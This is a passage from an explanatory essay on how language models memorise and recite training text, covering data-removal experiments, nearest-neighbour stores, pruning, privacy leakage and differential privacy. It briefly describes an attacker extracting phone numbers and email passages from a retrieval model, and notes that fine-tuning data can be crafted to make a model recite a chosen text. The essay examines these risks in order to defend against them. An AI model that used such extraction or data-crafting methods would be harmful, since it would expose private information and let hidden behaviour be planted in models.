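A model trained without a passage may still produce it word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The smallest model completed 76,648 of these sequences and the largest 175,813. They then removed the completed sequences from the data and retrained each model from scratch.

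When Liu and colleagues removed only exact copies of the memorised 50-token sequences from the training data, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. They searched the training data for text similar to a few of these, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates of every one that the filter had missed. The strictest filter removed any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence, and the models still completed about 1% of the sequences. These were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having stored them, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately build fine-tuning data that makes a model complete a chosen text, even though the data contains no long run of that text.

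The figure was higher in *Train Once, Answer All*, which combined ten experiments in one pretraining run on 210 billion tokens. In one experiment, the researchers took 1,000 sequences that an existing OLMo model with 1.5 billion parameters had memorised, and replaced all training text that contained an exact copy. A new model of the same design still completed 74.4% of the sequences. Many of the memorised sequences were software licences, and others were website boilerplate, such as an invitation to search for relatives on a genealogy site. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, which probably explains why the new model could still complete so much of it.

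Even the drop from 100% to 74.4% may not be entirely due to the removal. The researchers picked the sequences because one saved version of the original model completed them. Versions saved at other points in training completed fewer of them, although the model had trained on the same text.

Both experiments removed text that models recite, most of which other documents help to predict. It should be easier to stop a model from reciting unpredictable text. A model that predicts a passage badly can't recite it, so leaving the passage out of training works if the held-out score is accurate. But a reference model trained on a different collection can give a misleading score, as with the GMAT advertisement in the fine-tuning experiments.

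### Attaching a store to a network

Some language models combine a network with a store of training text, so part of what they know can be deleted record by record. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the best-known design, the kNN-LM. For every token in the training text, its store holds the token and a list of 1,024 numbers with which the network represents the preceding context. To predict the next token, the model computes the same kind of list for the current context x and retrieves the k records with the most similar lists. It then mixes two probabilities:

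p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Here p_LM is the network's own probability for token y. To compute p_kNN, the model gives each retrieved record a weight proportional to exp(−d), where d is its distance from the current context. It scales the weights so that they sum to 1, then adds the weights of the records whose next token is y. On a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million training tokens, Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved k = 1,024 records and set λ = 0.25. The store lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although the network had already trained on the same text.

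One of the paper's examples shows what deleting a stored passage would do. An article on an early New Zealand rugby team contains the words "a significant impact on the", followed by "development", to which the network gave a probability of 0.124. A stored passage about the team's captain ended almost the same way and got nearly all the weight. The table uses the four records that the paper prints and, for simplicity, treats them as the only neighbours after the deletion.

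| Stored passage | Next word | Weight | Weight after deleting the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's captain | development | 0.998 | – |
| A sports club | district | 0.00012 | 0.775 |
| A cricketer | game | 0.000034 | 0.219 |
| A series of video games | development | 0.00000092 | 0.006 |

Deleting the record from the store lowers the probability of "development" from 0.34 (0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124) to 0.09 (0.25 × 0.006 + 0.75 × 0.124), and "district" then has at least 0.19. The real model would spread the weight over a thousand other records, so "district" would gain less. But "development" can't fall below 0.093, because that part comes from the network, which the deletion doesn't change. Probabilities stay the same in contexts where the record was never retrieved.

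The store also seems to memorise text with less harm to predictions on new text than a network does. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second network without dropout, which limits memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. This network learned to predict its training text perfectly, but its perplexity on new text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the ordinary network. Combining it with the ordinary network improved the ordinary network's perplexity by only 0.1, whereas adding the store improved it by 1.9.

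However, some of the store's benefit doesn't come from looking up text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement without retrieving anything, by combining two of the network's internal representations.

### Pruning the store

Most research on shrinking these stores aims to make them faster. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) compares several methods. The best one merges each record with near neighbours that have the same next token and keeps a count of the merged records. Removing 40% of the records this way raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 16.65 to 16.86, compared with 18.66 without a store. On legal text, which the network had never trained on, perplexity rose from 12.64 to 13.33, compared with 106.56 without a store. The legal store was smaller, and He and colleagues suspect that it contained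 less redundancy.

Merging identical records resembles condensing, but it keeps the counts, which a language model needs for its probabilities. *Do not forget* notes that even in a classifier, replacing identical records with one record and a count doesn't reduce accuracy. Because merging keeps the counts, it does little for privacy. If twenty emails contain the same phone number, the merged record has a weight of twenty, whereas deduplication would leave one record with a weight of one.

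He and colleagues also tried deleting the records that rarely appeared among the nearest neighbours of other training contexts. These records are isolated, so some are probably exceptions. Deleting them worked less well than deleting records at random.

The closest match to the proposal comes from machine translation, where a store can hold contexts from earlier translations, each with the word that came next. *Efficient Cluster-Based k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation* (2022) tested deleting the 10% of records whose words the translation model found least probable, on the theory that these were poor translations. It compared this with deleting the most probable records, random records, and records made redundant by similar ones. Deleting redundant records generally harmed translation quality least, followed by random deletion, so deleting unpredictable records was generally worse than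 deleting at random. The comparison measured only translation quality, not how much of the store the translations repeated.

In a store of examples, accuracy can be hard to separate from copying. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, removed every stored passage that shared a run of eight or more tokens with the test text, along with the text around it. On Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, which removed about three quarters of the store's benefit. On books, it rose from 43.93 to 44.97, which removed only about 15% of the benefit. Wikipedia articles repeat one another's wording much more than books do, so much of the store's value there came from near-verbatim matches. A real filter could not select passages this way, because the selection depends on the test text. But the result suggests that stopping a store from repeating long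 phrases may reduce accuracy a lot on repetitive text and little elsewhere.

### What leaks from a store and a network

In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested how much private text an attacker could extract from a kNN-LM. They used GPT-2 as the network and treated the Enron emails as private. The attacker could only request completions and perplexities. In one test the attacker tried to recover phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, and in the other, most of the wording of whole passages.

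| Network | Store | Perplexity on new emails | Identifiers recovered | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | None | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | None | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public GPT-2 | Emails | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | Emails | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private store leaks more than a fine-tuned network, but the evidence is mixed. The store leaked seven more identifiers than the network but 29 fewer passages. The evidence is clearer that using both predicts new emails best and leaks the most.

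Replacing the identifiers with harmless substitutes, in both the store and the fine-tuning data, prevented the attacker from recovering any of the originals. The best substitutes were random phone numbers and addresses from public sources, which raised perplexity only from 16.12 to 16.38. This small increase fits the theory that details such as phone numbers are useless for predicting other text. Replacement works only for information that a program can recognise, and not for a sentence describing someone's illness.

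When they cleaned the store but left the network that reads the prompts fine-tuned on the original emails, the attacker still recovered 16 to 23 identifiers. That network also supplied p_LM, so it could produce identifiers that were no longer in the store. To be sure of a deletion, the owner of such a model has to both clean the store and retrain the network.

The store's settings also affect leakage. Giving the store more weight, by raising λ, improved predictions but leaked more private data. Retrieving more neighbours improved predictions and reduced leakage, since each private record then had less influence. Raising k in a nearest-neighbour classifier reduces the influence of exceptions in the same way.

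### Models made only of stored text

In *Memory-based Language Models*, van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues (2025) describe Olifant, a language model that has no neural network and is built from the type of nearest-neighbour learner used in the Tilburg experiments. It stores records, each consisting of four consecutive tokens and the one that follows. To predict a token, it finds the records that best match the last four tokens and chooses their most common continuation. Its accuracy only approaches that of GPT-2, a model from 2019. But with its fuller versions, users can trace a prediction to the records that produced it, and van den Bosch and colleagues suggest adding labels that link each record to its source document.

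Even a model that stores everything reproduces its text imperfectly. One experiment used stores of different sizes that all contained the same 486,655 tokens, and measured how many of those tokens the model predicted correctly from the four before them. It got 96.3% right when the store contained only those tokens, but 82.5% when the store held 100 million tokens. In the larger store, the same four tokens often appear elsewhere, and a different token follows them more often. If errors were independent, the chance of predicting 50 tokens in a row correctly would fall from about 15% to less than 1 in 10,000.

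The paper's fitted curve implies an accuracy of about 23% on text outside the store with 100 million tokens. Storing a passage therefore raises accuracy on it by about 60 percentage points, which is a rough estimate of the model's average counterfactual memorisation. The 23% accuracy without the passage shows that a stored-instance memory can rebuild missing text too. If someone deletes a licence notice from the store, the record is certain to be gone, as in the clinic, but the model may still produce most of the wording because other notices supply many of the same four-token contexts.

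Compressing Olifant's stored examples did little to prevent recitation. The compressed version arranges contexts in a tree, with the last token at the top and earlier tokens further down, and drops any branch whose most common continuation matches that of the branch above. Suppose the most common token after "at" is "the", but the only record for "Dana at" continues with the first digit of a phone number. The tree keeps that branch because its continuation differs. This rule made the tree 90% to 95% smaller and left accuracy on new text roughly unchanged. With 100 million tokens in the store, the model still predicted 80.0% of the stored test tokens correctly, compared with 82.5% before compression.

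van den Bosch (2026), in *Towards Green Text Generation*, used the compressed version to speed up a neural model, Mistral-7B. Olifant proposes several tokens, and Mistral checks them all at once and accepts those it would have chosen itself. On EU legal text, this made generation up to 2.43 times as fast, or 1.26 times when Mistral also reused its earlier computations. Apart from rare rounding differences, the output is what Mistral would have written alone. Deleting private text from Olifant's store therefore would not stop the combined system from reciting it if Mistral had memorised it.

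Other designs keep less than the full text. *The COUNT* (2026) adds to a neural model a table of how often each continuation follows a short context. According to the paper, such a table is less sensitive than the documents themselves, but counts for long, rare contexts can still reveal fragments of them. *Position Paper* (2025) proposes MeMo, a model that writes sequences directly into layers of memory and is meant to let its owner make it forget particular texts.

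### Which lessons from editing apply to networks

Scoring examples by held-out prediction works in much the same way for networks as for stored examples, and it has the same weaknesses. An example with copies elsewhere in the data can be predicted from them, so it isn't removed, and the score doesn't distinguish noise from exceptions.

Wilson's test uses the same stored examples and distance measure as the finished classifier, so it directly checks whether each record agrees with the neighbours that will decide future cases. A perplexity score is less closely tied to what a network will do, because it usually comes from a different model, which may have learned from different text.

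Removing a training example doesn't have the local effect on a network that deleting a record has on a nearest-neighbour memory. The memory's owner can delete a record, see which answers get worse, and restore it if necessary. With a network, each such trial requires another training run. Finding out whether a filter has removed useful exceptions therefore takes a lot of compute, which partly explains why pretraining experiments compare only a few cut-offs.

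Deleting an example from a memory of stored examples is certain to remove it, but that certainty only partly carries over to trained weights. A network can't have learned a passage from a document that was never in its training data, though it can learn the same words from other documents. Removing a document is therefore most reliable for text that appears nowhere else, such as a unique phone number, and least reliable for text that appears in many documents, such as a licence notice.

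### What differential privacy guarantees

Deleting examples by score gives no guarantee about the examples that remain. Differential privacy does. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one example. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Training methods usually provide this protection by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise.

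Suppose S contains all the models that would reveal Dana's phone number, and training without her email has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model. With ε = 1 and δ small enough to ignore, including her email can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. This limit holds whatever method an attacker uses and whatever other examples are in the data, so it still applies if other people's emails are removed. The guarantee is much weaker with ε = 8, where the limit is nearly 3,000 in a million.

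The same inequality limits counterfactual memorisation. Model accuracy on the invented news report discussed earlier was 0.20 without training on it and 0.85 with it. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, accuracy with training could be at most 0.54. The limit is tightest for the least predictable text, which is the text the proposal would delete. It does not stop a model from reproducing a licence notice that it can learn from other documents.

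Differential privacy has two important drawbacks. First, copies weaken it. If Dana's number appears in 20 emails and each counts as a separate example, the factor e^ε becomes e^(20ε), which is nearly 500 million for ε = 1 and makes the guarantee worthless. The trainer can avoid this by treating everything from one person as a single example, although other people's emails may also contain her number. Second, a model that can't depend much on any one example can't fit many singletons. Feldman's theory therefore predicts a loss of accuracy on rare cases, much as it does when exceptions are deleted.

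*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) suggests training the network with differential privacy and keeping private text in a store that its owner can update at any time. Differential privacy limits the influence of each example without reducing it to zero, so it does not support the paper's claim that this would guarantee weights free of private information. It also does not protect the store, and the paper warns that a model with access to its training text can copy directly from it. This arrangement is therefore safe only if everyone who can query the model is also allowed to read the store.
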